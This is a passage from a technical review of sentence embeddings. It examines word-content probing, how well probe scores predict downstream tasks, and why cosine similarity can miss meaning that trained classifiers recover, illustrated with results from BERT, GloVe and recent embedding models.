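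Their other two networks do not fit this explanation. When the BiLSTM kept only its last states instead of using max pooling, entailment training gave a lower word-content score than translation, 47.3% against 52.6% to 55.6%. It still gave better results on the STS Benchmark, at 74.2 against at most 69.9, and on the similarity dataset SICK-R, at 85.6 against at most 78.3. In the other network, which was convolutional, word content was 29.2% after entailment training and 41.3% to 51.5% after translation. Entailment training again did better on SICK-R, by at least five points, though not on the STS Benchmark. Entailment training can therefore give better results than translation on similarity tasks without making words easier to find.

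### Wang and Kuo's one-hot argument

Wang and Kuo concluded in 2020 that a good word-content score alone does not guarantee a good sentence embedding, because p-mean scored highest on word content but not on downstream tasks. They also argued that if word content were enough, averaging one-hot vectors would perform perfectly, which it does not.

The argument has two premises, neither supported by cited measurements. The first is that averaged one-hot vectors would do almost perfectly on word content. This is safe to accept, because each word keeps its own dimension in the average.

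The second premise is that such vectors do badly at something that matters. In the 2017 STS competition, the baseline of Cer and colleagues compared vectors of this kind and scored almost 20 points below the best systems. The one-hot vector for "bathing" is no more similar to the one for "washing" than to the one for "potato", so two sentences that express the same meaning in different words look unrelated. One-hot vectors also cannot represent how words fit together. On three tests where guessing gives 50%, the Naive Bayes classifier of Conneau and colleagues, which also treats words as separate symbols, scored 49.5% at detecting whether two words had changed places, 50.5% at detecting whether two clauses had, and 38.0% at detecting whether a word was out of place.

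The argument does refute the claim that word content is sufficient, but Conneau and colleagues had not made that claim. A positive correlation can have many exceptions. Wang and Kuo also inferred from the correlation that word content is the most important linguistic property, which the correlation doesn't establish. Word content might correlate with every task because it helps, or because some forms of training lower all the scores at once.

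Their own results show no sign of a general relationship. The rank correlation between word-content score and average score on seven similarity datasets is 0.01 across the nine encoders for which they report both. This figure is rough because the word-content scores in their table appear to come from two different readouts.

Their table also understates p-mean's performance on transfer tasks. It lists 73.2% for p-mean on the opinion phrases, but Perone and colleagues had measured 89.09%. This is probably a copying error, because the other seven p-mean entries agree with the earlier results and 73.2% is also the entry for paraphrases. Correcting it raises p-mean's average over eight tasks from 81.8% to about 83.8%, just ahead of Skip-Thought but still behind InferSent (85.8%) and the encoders built on BERT.

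An encoder also doesn't need a near-perfect word-content score to get good results. The Universal Sentence Encoder gets good results with a score of 54.19%. That is still more than 500 times the score expected from guessing among 1,000 words, so the encoder preserves a lot of information about the words, and it may preserve more in a form that logistic regression cannot read. Its results therefore don't show that a good encoder can do without word information.

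### How far words alone can go

Many transfer tasks require little more than the right words. Conneau and colleagues included averaged fastText vectors in their comparison, along with stronger encoders from other research groups. The best results came from an encoder trained on several tasks at once. If guessing counts as 0% and this encoder as 100%, the averages reach the following levels:

| Task | Guessing | Averaged fastText | Best encoder | Share of the gain |
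|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion or fact | 50.0 | 91.8 | 93.8 | 95% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 50.0 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 92% |
| Opinion phrases | 68.8 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 88% |
| Question types | 21.2 | 83.4 | 94.0 | 85% |
| Entailment | 56.7 | 78.9 | 87.4 | 72% |
| Paraphrases | 66.5 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 67% |
| Product reviews | 63.8 | 80.2 | 88.6 | 66% |

An encoder that made words hard to detect in its embeddings would be at a disadvantage on most of these tasks. A simple classifier can recognise a negative review from words like "dull" and "pointless", as long as it can detect them in the embedding. This probably explains part of the positive correlation in the 2018 data.

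The averages contain more than word identity, however. Trained vectors for "dull" and "tedious" are similar, so a classifier that has learned from one word can respond to the other. The word-content task doesn't measure this similarity. An encoder that made the two words harder to tell apart could score lower on the probe and still do just as well on reviews. In 2019, Eger and colleagues recommended adding harder tasks, on which encoders that ignore word order can't compete as easily.

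Some evidence from large language models also suggests that embeddings of words in the wrong order can be useful. *ReverseEOL* (2026) combines a model's embedding of a text with its embedding of the same text in another order. Adding an embedding of the randomly shuffled text improved results on both STS and MTEB, though adding one of the reversed text helped more. The gain may not come from the words alone, because a token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, and changing the order lets words from early in the text draw on later ones.

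### Other languages

In 2020 Eger and colleagues tested whether probe scores predict performance on three tasks in English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting questions by type, and deciding whether a sentence argues for a position, argues against it, or makes no argument. They used seven encoders, from averaged word vectors to BERT. Word-content scores correlated positively with performance on the sentiment task in every language except Georgian. Different probes predicted performance on the argument task in English and Georgian, and none did in Turkish or Russian.

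A different probe, which tests whether the verb agrees with its subject, was the most reliable predictor, correlating positively in seven of the twelve combinations of language and task. Sentence length correlated positively with later tasks only in English and negatively only in Georgian. Eger and colleagues found little or no systematic relationship overall and warned that such results may depend heavily on the choice of encoders.

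The Georgian exception may be due as much to the data as to the language. The word-content classes were less balanced in Georgian than in the other languages, with four times as many sentences for the most common word as for the rarest. The sentiment labels for Georgian tweets came from emojis. With only seven encoders, a change in one or two scores could also erase a positive correlation.

### Predicting results on paragraphs

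In *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings on tasks that involve several sentences. They turned each sentence into one vector with a frozen encoder, then trained a transformer that received only these vectors. The tasks were to reorder shuffled sentences, decide whether a paragraph entails a statement, and label the role of each sentence in a scientific abstract, such as method or result.

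They then correlated the accuracy of these models with other measures of the encoders. One was the average score on the ten probing tasks, of which word content is only one. Another came from training a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from its embedding. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words the reconstruction shares with the original, while BERTScore compares the two through BERT's token vectors and so gives credit for similar meaning. These are the rank correlations:

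| Measure | Ordering, stories | Entailment | Ordering, scientific abstracts | Sentence roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten probes, different encoders | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| MTEB, different encoders | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| Ten probes, BERT with different pooling | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| MTEB, BERT with different pooling | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-1, different encoders | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
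| BERTScore, different encoders | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The probes predicted accuracy at least as well when all the embeddings came from BERT and differed only in layer or pooling. On two of the four tasks, they predicted it much better. Similarly, of the two 2018 studies, the one that compared closely related encoders found a strong correlation, and the one that compared very different encoders found none. Sancheti and colleagues attribute the results to syntactic properties and to properties that connect sentences. But an average over ten probes cannot isolate syntax, because it also includes word content and sentence length.

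The reconstruction scores bear more directly on word content. ROUGE-1, which measures how many of the original words a decoder recovers from an embedding, predicted the embedding's usefulness less well on all four tasks than a score for how close the reconstruction came in meaning. The gap ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. The comparison covers only a handful of encoders, all related to BERT, and a decoder that models English well can supply some words without getting them from the embedding.

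## Why cosine similarity can miss meaning that a classifier finds

Cosine similarity has no weights to train, and large entries in an embedding affect it more than small ones. A trained classifier can give a small entry a large weight. Two sentences can therefore differ in meaning in a way that a classifier detects every time but that barely changes the cosine between their embeddings.

### A three-number example

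Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding record which words a sentence uses, and the third records what the sentence means. An anchor, the sentence to compare the others with, has the embedding (3, 0, 1). A paraphrase has the same meaning in different words, at (0, 3, 1). A lexical distractor, which shares most of the anchor's words but differs in meaning, is at (3, 0, −1). All three vectors have length √10, so

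cos(anchor, paraphrase) = (0 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.1

cos(anchor, distractor) = (9 + 0 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

By cosine, the distractor is far more similar to the anchor than the paraphrase is. Yet linear probes for word content and for meaning would both score 100% on these embeddings. The first number minus the second is 3 or −3, depending on the words, and the sign of the third number gives the meaning.

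The cosine fails because meaning accounts for only 1 of the 10 units of squared length, so it can move the cosine by only 0.1 up or down, while the words can contribute up to 0.9. Multiplying the third number in each vector by 3 would reverse the order, giving the paraphrase a cosine of 0.5 and the distractor 0. Any factor above about 2.1 puts the paraphrase first. The stretched vectors contain the same information as the originals, since dividing the third number by the same factor restores them.

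A linear classifier can't compare two sentences from their concatenated embeddings alone, for the same reason that the yes-or-no word probe needed a hidden layer. SentEval's inputs work because they include the product of the two embeddings at each position. The product of the third numbers is 1 for the anchor and its paraphrase and −1 for the anchor and the distractor, and the classifier can learn to put all its weight on that product.

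### BERT under two readouts

Real encoders show the same mismatch. In Wang and Kuo's results, averaged BERT scores close to Sentence-BERT on transfer tasks but far below it on similarity. The last two columns of the table below split the similarity average by readout. Similarity figures are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100, and transfer figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Embedding | Eight transfer tasks | Seven similarity datasets | Five of these, by cosine | The other two, by trained readout |
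|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS vector | 84.9 | 38.9 | 30.1 | 61.1 |
| BERT, average | 85.1 | 61.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 |
| Sentence-BERT | 86.0 | 72.5 | 69.9 | 79.2 |

Averaged BERT trails Sentence-BERT by 0.9 points on the transfer tasks and by 11 on similarity. The similarity gap is 13 points on the five datasets that use cosine and about six on the two that use a trained readout. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the readout may not account for the whole difference. BERT's CLS vector almost matches averaged BERT on the transfer tasks, but its similarity score is more than 22 points lower.

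Wang and Kuo explain this by the readout. The small network they use for transfer tasks can give some dimensions more importance than others, while cosine treats them all alike. (More exactly, cosine weights each dimension by the size of its entries, which is what goes wrong in the three-number example.)

The readout is probably not the only cause, because the transfer tasks also require different information. Six of the eight tasks involve a single sentence, and averaged BERT scores higher than Sentence-BERT on two of these, by 5.2 points at classifying questions and 1.4 at telling opinion from fact. It falls furthest behind on the two tasks that compare sentences, by 3.0 points on paraphrases and 4.1 on entailment. Sentence-BERT's training on sentence pairs may have made comparisons easier even for a trained classifier.

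### Anisotropy and normalisation

An embedding space is anisotropic if its vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Ethayarajh (2019) measured this in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* by averaging the cosines between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different sentences. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine therefore means little without such a baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are unusually different.

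A narrow cone does not by itself put pairs in the wrong order. Suppose every vector in the three-number example gets a fourth number, 10. The cosines rise from 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.92 and 0.98, but the distractor still has the higher cosine. For vectors of equal length, adding the same new component to all of them never changes the order of their cosines, so it cannot change a rank correlation. Large components do more harm if their values vary between sentences for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

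Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, suspected that word frequency was one reason cosine similarity can miss meaning in BERT's sentence embeddings. In BERT's table of word vectors, the vectors of the 100 most common words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for words ranked beyond 5,000. Rarer words were also further from their nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues inferred that sentence embeddings are distorted in the same way.

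They also measured how closely BERT's cosines follow the wording of a pair. For the validation pairs of the STS Benchmark, they computed the edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, and correlated it with similarity. The rank correlation was −24.61 for human ratings and −50.49 for BERT's cosines, on a scale where −100 is a perfect inverse relationship. Some relationship is to be expected, because sentences with similar wording often do have similar meanings, but BERT's cosines depend on wording much more than people's judgements do. Li and colleagues give the example of "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant", which differ by one word and have opposite meanings. (Edit distance also tends to grow with sentence length, so it is only a rough measure of shared wording.)

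To correct the cosines, Li and colleagues trained a normalising flow, an invertible neural network, to map BERT's embeddings to vectors that follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. They kept BERT fixed and used no similarity ratings in training. After the mapping, cosine's correlation with edit distance weakened from −50.49 to −28.01, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 59.30 to 74.09.

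The mapping is invertible, so the new vectors keep all the information in the old ones, including the information about the sentence's words. Yet their cosine similarity depends less on wording.

Li and colleagues trained the flow on the same sentences they later tested it on, but without the ratings. This raised the smaller BERT model's average rank correlation across seven datasets by 5.9 points. Training the flow on sentences from entailment datasets instead raised it by only 1.7 points.

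Simpler corrections also help. These are rank correlations on the STS Benchmark, multiplied by 100:

| Treatment of BERT's embeddings | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 47.29 |
| Standardise every dimension | 55.46 |
| Delete the 10 strongest directions | 60.40 |
| Standardise and delete 6 directions | 63.51 |
| Normalising flow | 65.62 |

Standardising a dimension means subtracting its average over all sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. Deleting directions from the embeddings removes information but raises the cosine score by 13 points, so a low cosine score is poor evidence that an embedding lacks information about meaning.

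Standardisation can also change a comparison between encoders. In 2019, Eger and colleagues tested nine encoders on the STS Benchmark, using cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, before and after standardising every dimension and scaling each embedding to length 1. Averaged GloVe's score rose from 0.41 to 0.62, while the Universal Sentence Encoder's stayed at 0.70. The gap between the best and worst encoder shrank from 29 points to 9. Much of the more complex encoders' apparent advantage had come from the scale of their dimensions. GloVe's rank correlation also improved, from 0.44 to 0.58, so the choice of Pearson correlation does not explain its gain.

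Standardisation gives every dimension the same spread, but it doesn't identify which dimensions matter for meaning. In the three-number example, adding a fourth sentence at (0, 3, −1) makes both sets of words occur with both meanings. Standardising then turns the anchor into (1, −1, 1), the paraphrase into (−1, 1, 1) and the distractor into (1, −1, −1). The anchor's cosine is now −0.33 with the paraphrase and 0.33 with the distractor. The distractor still scores higher because words take up two dimensions and meaning only one. Correcting this requires information about which differences matter, such as human ratings. Eger and colleagues recommended replacing cosine with a learned similarity function for this kind of test.

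### Two embeddings of the same sentence

Cosine can also be low between embeddings that contain much the same information. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) embedded each sentence as the average of its token vectors, as its CLS vector and as the vector of one random token, using BERT and the related models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. They compared the cosines between these embeddings with how well a linear probe did on 216 language tasks when given each embedding.

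In Electra, the average and the CLS vector were almost perpendicular but performed similarly on tasks about word forms, grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two were close together but often performed very differently. On one task about the grammar of questions, Nastase and Merlo report that Electra's average scored 0.919 and its CLS vector 0.844, while RoBERTa's average scored 0.957 and its CLS vector 0.402.

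They also trained a network to recognise sentence structure from one type of embedding and tested it on the others. With Electra, this worked across all three types, so the nearly perpendicular vectors must encode the structure in a similar way. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of about 0.01, but a classifier that uses only the third number gives both the same output.

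These results show that cosine similarity is an unreliable measure of how much information two embeddings share. They do not measure how often applications go wrong, because in practice nobody compares the CLS vector of one sentence with the average vector of another.

### Distractors that share the anchor's words

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested recent models with triplets like the one in the three-number example. Each triplet has an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a lexical distractor q. They scale the embeddings to length 1 and measure the distance δ between each pair. The model succeeds on a triplet only if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Over N triplets,

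success rate = (1/N) Σ 1[δ(a, p) < min(δ(a, q), δ(p, q))]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For vectors of length 1, δ² = 2 − 2 cos, so the shortest distance always belongs to the pair with the highest cosine. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third. The three-number example would count as a failure.

The triplets come from two datasets. CounterFact contains unfinished statements of fact. For the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". Rizwan and colleagues built 125,000 triplets from 5,000 such facts. SugarCrepe++ contains image captions, of which they used the text only, with 4,752 triplets of five types:

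| Change in the distractor | Anchor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | Time pieces on the wall | Time pieces on the ceiling |
| Replace an attribute | A table with open pizza boxes | A table with closed pizza boxes |
| Replace a relation | A motorcycle parked inside a building | A motorcycle parked outside a building |
| Swap two objects | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake |
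| Swap attributes | Brown water flows from a hydrant | Water flows from a brown hydrant |

(All rows except the fourth are shortened here.) The two captions in the spoon and cupcake example contain exactly the same words. Any average of fixed word vectors would give them a cosine of 1 and so fail on this triplet, however well it preserved the words.

Rizwan and colleagues tested two families of open language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after training to follow instructions. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. They took embeddings from every layer, both by averaging the token vectors and by using the last token's vector.

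The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, so they could distinguish different people in otherwise similar statements. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object changed and poorly when only an attribute or a relation did. For example, they often failed to distinguish "inside" from "outside" in otherwise identical captions. Training for similarity had reduced the influence of shared words but had not removed it.

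Word information partly explains the success on CounterFact. The paraphrase keeps the name "Justin Fleming" and the distractor replaces it, so an embedding that gives names a lot of weight will get the triplet right. In SugarCrepe++, the decisive word is often a common adjective or preposition, or there is no decisive word. The cosine depends on which words the embedding emphasises, and a word-content score does not measure this.

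Among the ordinary language models, averaging the token vectors generally worked better than using the last token's vector, especially on CounterFact. Instruction training made little difference in the first half of the layers. In later layers, success rates rose faster in the instruction-trained models than in the others, but failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common. The wording of the instruction given to the model hardly affected the pattern for averaged vectors.

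Shared words can also mislead a measure that compares individual tokens. BERTScore matches each token vector in one text with the most similar token vector in another and averages the cosines. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a distractor for each of 500 documents, reusing the document's words but writing about something else. The distractor's BERTScore was at least as high as the real summary's in 64% of cases. The same happened in 20% of cases with BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

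### Where word identity is hardest to read

If shared words mislead the cosine, one might expect most errors in the layers where individual words are easiest to read. To test this, Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to identify the input token at each position. For a token's vector h, the probe computes

z = W h + b

and compares z by cosine with every entry in the model's own table of token vectors. A softmax turns these cosines into probabilities. The matrix W starts out as the identity, which leaves h unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages it from moving far from there. The training text consists of Wikipedia passages cut into sequences of 50 tokens.

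Token identity was easiest to read in the earliest layers. It became harder to read towards the middle of the network, somewhat easier after that, and harder again near the end. Success on the triplets was lowest in the middle layers, so errors from shared words were most common where token identity was hardest to read.

Lexical bias in similarity thus differs from a high word-content score. A probe's success depends on whether a word stands out from the other candidates and from noise, while the cosine depends on how large the word differences are compared with the differences in meaning. Suppose a layer halves the word numbers in the three-number example and divides the meaning number by five, so that the anchor becomes (1.5, 0, 0.2). If the noise stays the same, the words are harder to identify, but the cosine between anchor and distractor rises from 0.8 to 0.97 because the meaning number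 has shrunk more than the word numbers.

Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on classification, retrieval and STS tasks from MTEB also dipped or stagnated in the middle layers before improving near the top. A word-sense probe on Gemma 3 showed a similar dip. The middle layers thus lost readable information about both words and meaning. However, reranking results stayed almost constant with depth and clustering generally improved, so the dip does not affect every use of embeddings.

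This is a correlation across the layers of a few models, and Rizwan and colleagues say their probes do not establish a cause. Their probe also reads each token's vector at its own position, whereas the word-content probe has to find a word in a single vector for the whole sentence. A layer's tokens could be hard to identify individually while their average still scores fairly well on word content.

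### Negation and opposites

A negation can change a sentence's meaning completely while adding only one word. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, using a sentence of more than 40 words about grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, but negating the sentence gives 0.98. The change that kept the meaning much the same moved the embedding further than the one that reversed it. This is a single example, and any small edit to a sentence this long has little effect on the embedding.

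*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses the same idea to test embedding models by comparing the cosines after harmless insertions with those after negation. Only some of the models separated the two kinds of change.

When cosine similarity fails in this way, the embedding may still encode the negation. For the text encoders of models that match images with text, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of a concept from the embedding of the same concept with "not" in front. The difference was 31% as long as the embedding, and its direction was similar across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. A classifier could use this consistent direction to detect negation. But if the two embeddings have equal length, a difference of this size means the cosine between them is still about 0.95.

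Antonyms cause a similar problem. Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker (2023), in *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders*, replaced one verb or adjective in a sentence with its antonym, for example "declined" with "accepted". They checked whether a paraphrase was closer to the original than the antonym version was. For all five encoders they tested, including Sentence-BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder, the antonym version was usually closer.

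The number of changed words helps to explain this. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, news sentences had an average cosine of 0.949 with copies in which one word was replaced by a synonym, but real paraphrases from the same dataset averaged only 0.78. Paraphrases change many words, and in news they often also add or drop a detail. The test therefore requires one important change to lower the cosine more than several unimportant ones, and nothing in an untrained cosine ensures that it will.

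Experiments on single words suggest the same thing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared internal vectors in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Vectors for the same word in two different senses had a higher cosine than vectors for two different words with the same meaning. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine separated antonyms from synonyms poorly, although trained probes could recover the distinction. But the probes were tested on words in a prompt and cosine on words without one, so the two tests differed in input as well as readout.

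### The same words in a different order

Reordering a sentence keeps its word content the same, so it is the strictest test of whether a readout responds to anything else. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, swapped words within sentences, changing "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike" to "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man", for example. They trained a small network to tell normal sentences from altered ones. With averaged GloVe vectors, the network was exactly at chance on all three kinds of reordering, as expected. It did best with BERT and RoBERTa, so their embeddings contain information about word order that a classifier can use.

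Cosine similarity reflects little of this. When Mahajan and colleagues swapped three pairs of words in each sentence, the jumbled version usually had a higher cosine similarity to the original than a paraphrase did, for all five encoders. They also tested Sentence-BERT on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with very similar wording, only some of which are paraphrases. The average cosine was 0.97 for paraphrases and 0.96 for the other pairs. On pairs of questions from Quora, where wording varies more, the averages were 0.87 and 0.56. Sentence-BERT averaged 86.9% on seven classification tasks from SentEval.

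Even with averages only 0.01 apart, cosine could still separate the pairs reliably if the cosines hardly varied. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, used a better measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deng selected pairs from an extended version of PAWS so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases shared about the same proportion of words, which made counting shared words useless. On 900 English pairs, most of the 19 embedding models scored between 0.55 and 0.65 by cosine, and the best reached 0.70.

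Here, training a linear probe on the frozen embeddings hardly helped, raising one model's score from 0.588 to 0.607 and the best model's from 0.701 to 0.710. Deng concludes that the problem is more than a poor choice of directions. The lesson of the three-number example, where a linear classifier easily finds the meaning, therefore does not always hold.

Some of Deng's further evidence is weak. For ordinary language models, Deng also gave a linear probe the two sentence vectors joined end to end, and it scored near chance. A linear probe cannot compare two vectors joined this way, so it could not have recognised a paraphrase even from ideal embeddings. The probe that received the vectors' products and differences is a fairer test, and it scored at most 0.64.

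A more powerful readout, a network with a hidden layer trained on 49,000 pairs, recovered part of the information and scored 0.72 to 0.75 on the vectors of several language models. Scores were much higher when Deng put both sentences into the same input. A linear probe on the last token then scored between 0.90 and 0.96 for most of the larger models, with only about 1,200 training pairs. In this set-up, attention can compare the sentences word by word before the model reduces them to a single vector.

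However, reading the sentences together is not enough. Rerankers, which do this to sort search results, ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 in Deng's test. Some of them score how relevant a passage is to a query, and a passage may still be on topic after its words are rearranged.

Deng also retrained three embedding models on PAWS pairs so that their cosines would respond to such changes. Their AUC rose to 0.87–0.93, but their rank correlation on the STS Benchmark fell from 0.87–0.90 to 0.61–0.62, and they became worse at recognising duplicate questions with matched wording.

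## What masked language modelling keeps

A classifier can detect word order in BERT's vectors, although nobody trained BERT to represent whole sentences. Its main training task, masked language modelling (MLM), is to fill in words missing from a text. The loss for this task helps explain why an average of BERT's token vectors preserves word order better than word identity.

### One training step

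Devlin and colleagues pick 15% of the token positions in each passage at random. They replace a picked token with a mask marker 80% of the time, replace it with a random token 10% of the time, and leave it unchanged the other 10%. Let x be the original text, x̃ the altered text and M the set of picked positions. The transformer computes a final vector h_i for each position of x̃. As in the word-content probe, a softmax turns h_i into probabilities p_i(w), here for every token w in the vocabulary, using a weight vector u_w and a number b_w for each token.

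Training adjusts the vectors u, the numbers b and the transformer's own weights to minimise

L_MLM = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log p_i(x_i)

Take the sentence "my dog is hairy", which Devlin and colleagues use as an illustration. If the procedure picks the fourth token, the model usually receives "my dog is" and a mask marker. Suppose it gives "hairy" a probability of 2%. The loss is then −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, compared with 10.3 for guessing evenly among 30,000 tokens. The loss falls fastest if h_4 moves in the direction

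u_hairy − Σ_w p_4(w) u_w

This is towards the vector of the right word and away from the average of all the words' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. If the step raises the probability of "hairy" to 3%, the loss falls to 3.5. The final vectors for "my", "dog" and "is" have no terms of their own in this step, so they change only as a side effect of improving the fourth. (Real passages have up to 512 tokens, which gives about 77 predictions per passage.)

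This loss doesn't depend on the average of the token vectors, or on whether two sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors. It also doesn't depend directly on the final CLS vector, because the model doesn't predict a word at that position.

BERT's second training task, next-sentence prediction, does train the CLS vector. The model receives two passages and uses the CLS vector to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text, as it does in half the pairs, or came from somewhere else. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, a man goes to the store, and the second passage is either about him buying milk or about penguins. Roughly comparing the passages' topics is often enough to decide, and BERT gets 97% to 98% of the pairs right. At that accuracy, most pairs contribute little to the loss. The task also concerns the relation between two passages, while someone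 who uses the CLS vector as a sentence embedding usually gives BERT only one.

### Words that fit their context

The random and unchanged tokens affect what BERT learns about visible words. Suppose the model has to make a prediction at a position where it sees the word v. This may be the original word or a random replacement, and the procedure produces both equally often. Let q(v) be the probability of v given only the rest of the text. A random replacement is v with probability 1/30,000, so by Bayes' rule the chance that v is the original word is about

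q(v) / (q(v) + 1/30,000)

If the context gives v a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 97% chance that v is the original word. At one in a million, the chance is only 3%.

To reach the lowest loss, the model therefore has to preserve the identity of a visible word and also estimate how well the word fits its surroundings. This estimate helps detect swapped words. In "What you are doing out there?", "you" and "are" are both common, but each is unlikely in its position.

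Only 3% of all tokens are both picked and visible, so this pressure is weaker than the pressure to predict masked words. Devlin and colleagues also tried replacing every picked token with the mask marker, which removes this pressure. Frozen vectors from that model were slightly worse for recognising names, scoring 94.0 instead of 94.9.

### Averaged BERT against averaged GloVe

A simple model shows what to expect when these vectors are averaged. Write the final vector of each token as

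h_i = a(w_i) + c_i

where a(w_i) depends only on the word and c_i contains what the context adds. The average over a sentence of n tokens is then

(1/n) Σ a(w_i) + (1/n) Σ c_i

The first sum is an average of fixed word vectors, in which the vectors of words other than the one being probed partly cancel. The context parts probably cancel less, because they come from the same sentence and may point in similar directions. They add noise for a word-content probe, but they also contain information about how the words fit together, and the average preserves whatever they have in common. Averaged BERT should therefore do worse than averaged GloVe on word content and better on word order.

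The results of Wang and Kuo show both effects. These are accuracies in per cent, all from a network with 50 hidden units:

| Embedding | Word content | Swapped words | Odd word | Clause inversion | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 80.61 | 49.90 | 53.15 | 54.15 | 71.77 |
| BERT, average | 61.11 | 88.80 | 66.76 | 72.59 | 84.08 |
| BERT, CLS vector | 50.15 | 86.41 | 64.87 | 74.32 | 68.05 |

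Averaged BERT scores almost 20 points lower than averaged GloVe on word content and almost 39 points higher on swapped words, where GloVe is at chance. Vector size cannot explain BERT's lower word-content score, since BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and GloVe's have 300. The earlier estimate for random vectors suggests that 768 dimensions would be enough for nearly 100% on 15-word sentences. The narrow network may lower both word-content scores. GloVe scored about eight points lower with it than with logistic regression, and the drop for BERT could be larger or smaller.

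The CLS vector scores 11 points lower than the average on word content and 16 points lower on sentence length, but it detects reordered words and clauses about as well. Attention determines how much of each token enters the CLS vector, whereas an average gives every token the same weight.

Wang and Kuo write that masked language modelling concentrates on words and phrases, while next-sentence prediction captures relations between sentences. The scores agree with this for words in context, since BERT's training makes a misplaced word easy to detect. It is misleading for word identity, because a probe identifies words less often from BERT's encoding than from an average of fixed word vectors.

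### How word content changes with depth

These scores describe only BERT's last layer. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the ten probing tasks on the CLS vector of all twelve layers. A selection of their results, in per cent:

| Layer | Word content | Swapped words | Clause inversion | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 93.9 |
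| 2 | 65.0 | 55.8 | 58.5 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 74.4 | 58.1 | 94.2 |
| 6 | 63.5 | 82.9 | 71.1 | 88.4 |
| 9 | 47.9 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| 11 | 42.8 | 86.8 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| 12 | 49.1 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 69.5 |

The word-content score is low in layer 1 because the probe uses the CLS vector. This vector is the same for every sentence before the first layer, so it contains nothing about the words until attention mixes them in. The word-content score peaks in layer 4 and falls 27 points by layer 11, while the scores for swapped words and clause inversion keep rising until layer 9. In layer 12, the scores for word content and swapped words are close to those Wang and Kuo report.

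Jawahar and colleagues also tested BERT with random weights. Its word-content score was at most 0.5% in every layer, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The untrained BiLSTM of Conneau and colleagues had scored 88.8%, but it used max pooling and trained word vectors. In an untrained transformer, each word probably contributes only a little to the CLS vector, and the random word vectors don't help. A probe could still predict sentence length from the untrained BERT's last layer with 90.9% accuracy, 21 points higher than from the trained BERT's. Training therefore made words much easier to recover from the CLS vector, but made sentence length harder to recover.

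*Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) tests embeddings from BERT's layers on SentEval's transfer and probing tasks. Without further training, the embeddings did poorly on semantic similarity and on surface information, which includes word content and sentence length. Jawahar and colleagues found that word content and sentence length are easier to recover from layers 2 to 6 than from the top layer, so adding one of those layers to the top one might help.

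A token's own vector can also lose information about the word and regain it in later layers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture on the same text for three tasks: masked language modelling, next-token prediction and translation. They collected vectors from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about the token at that position.

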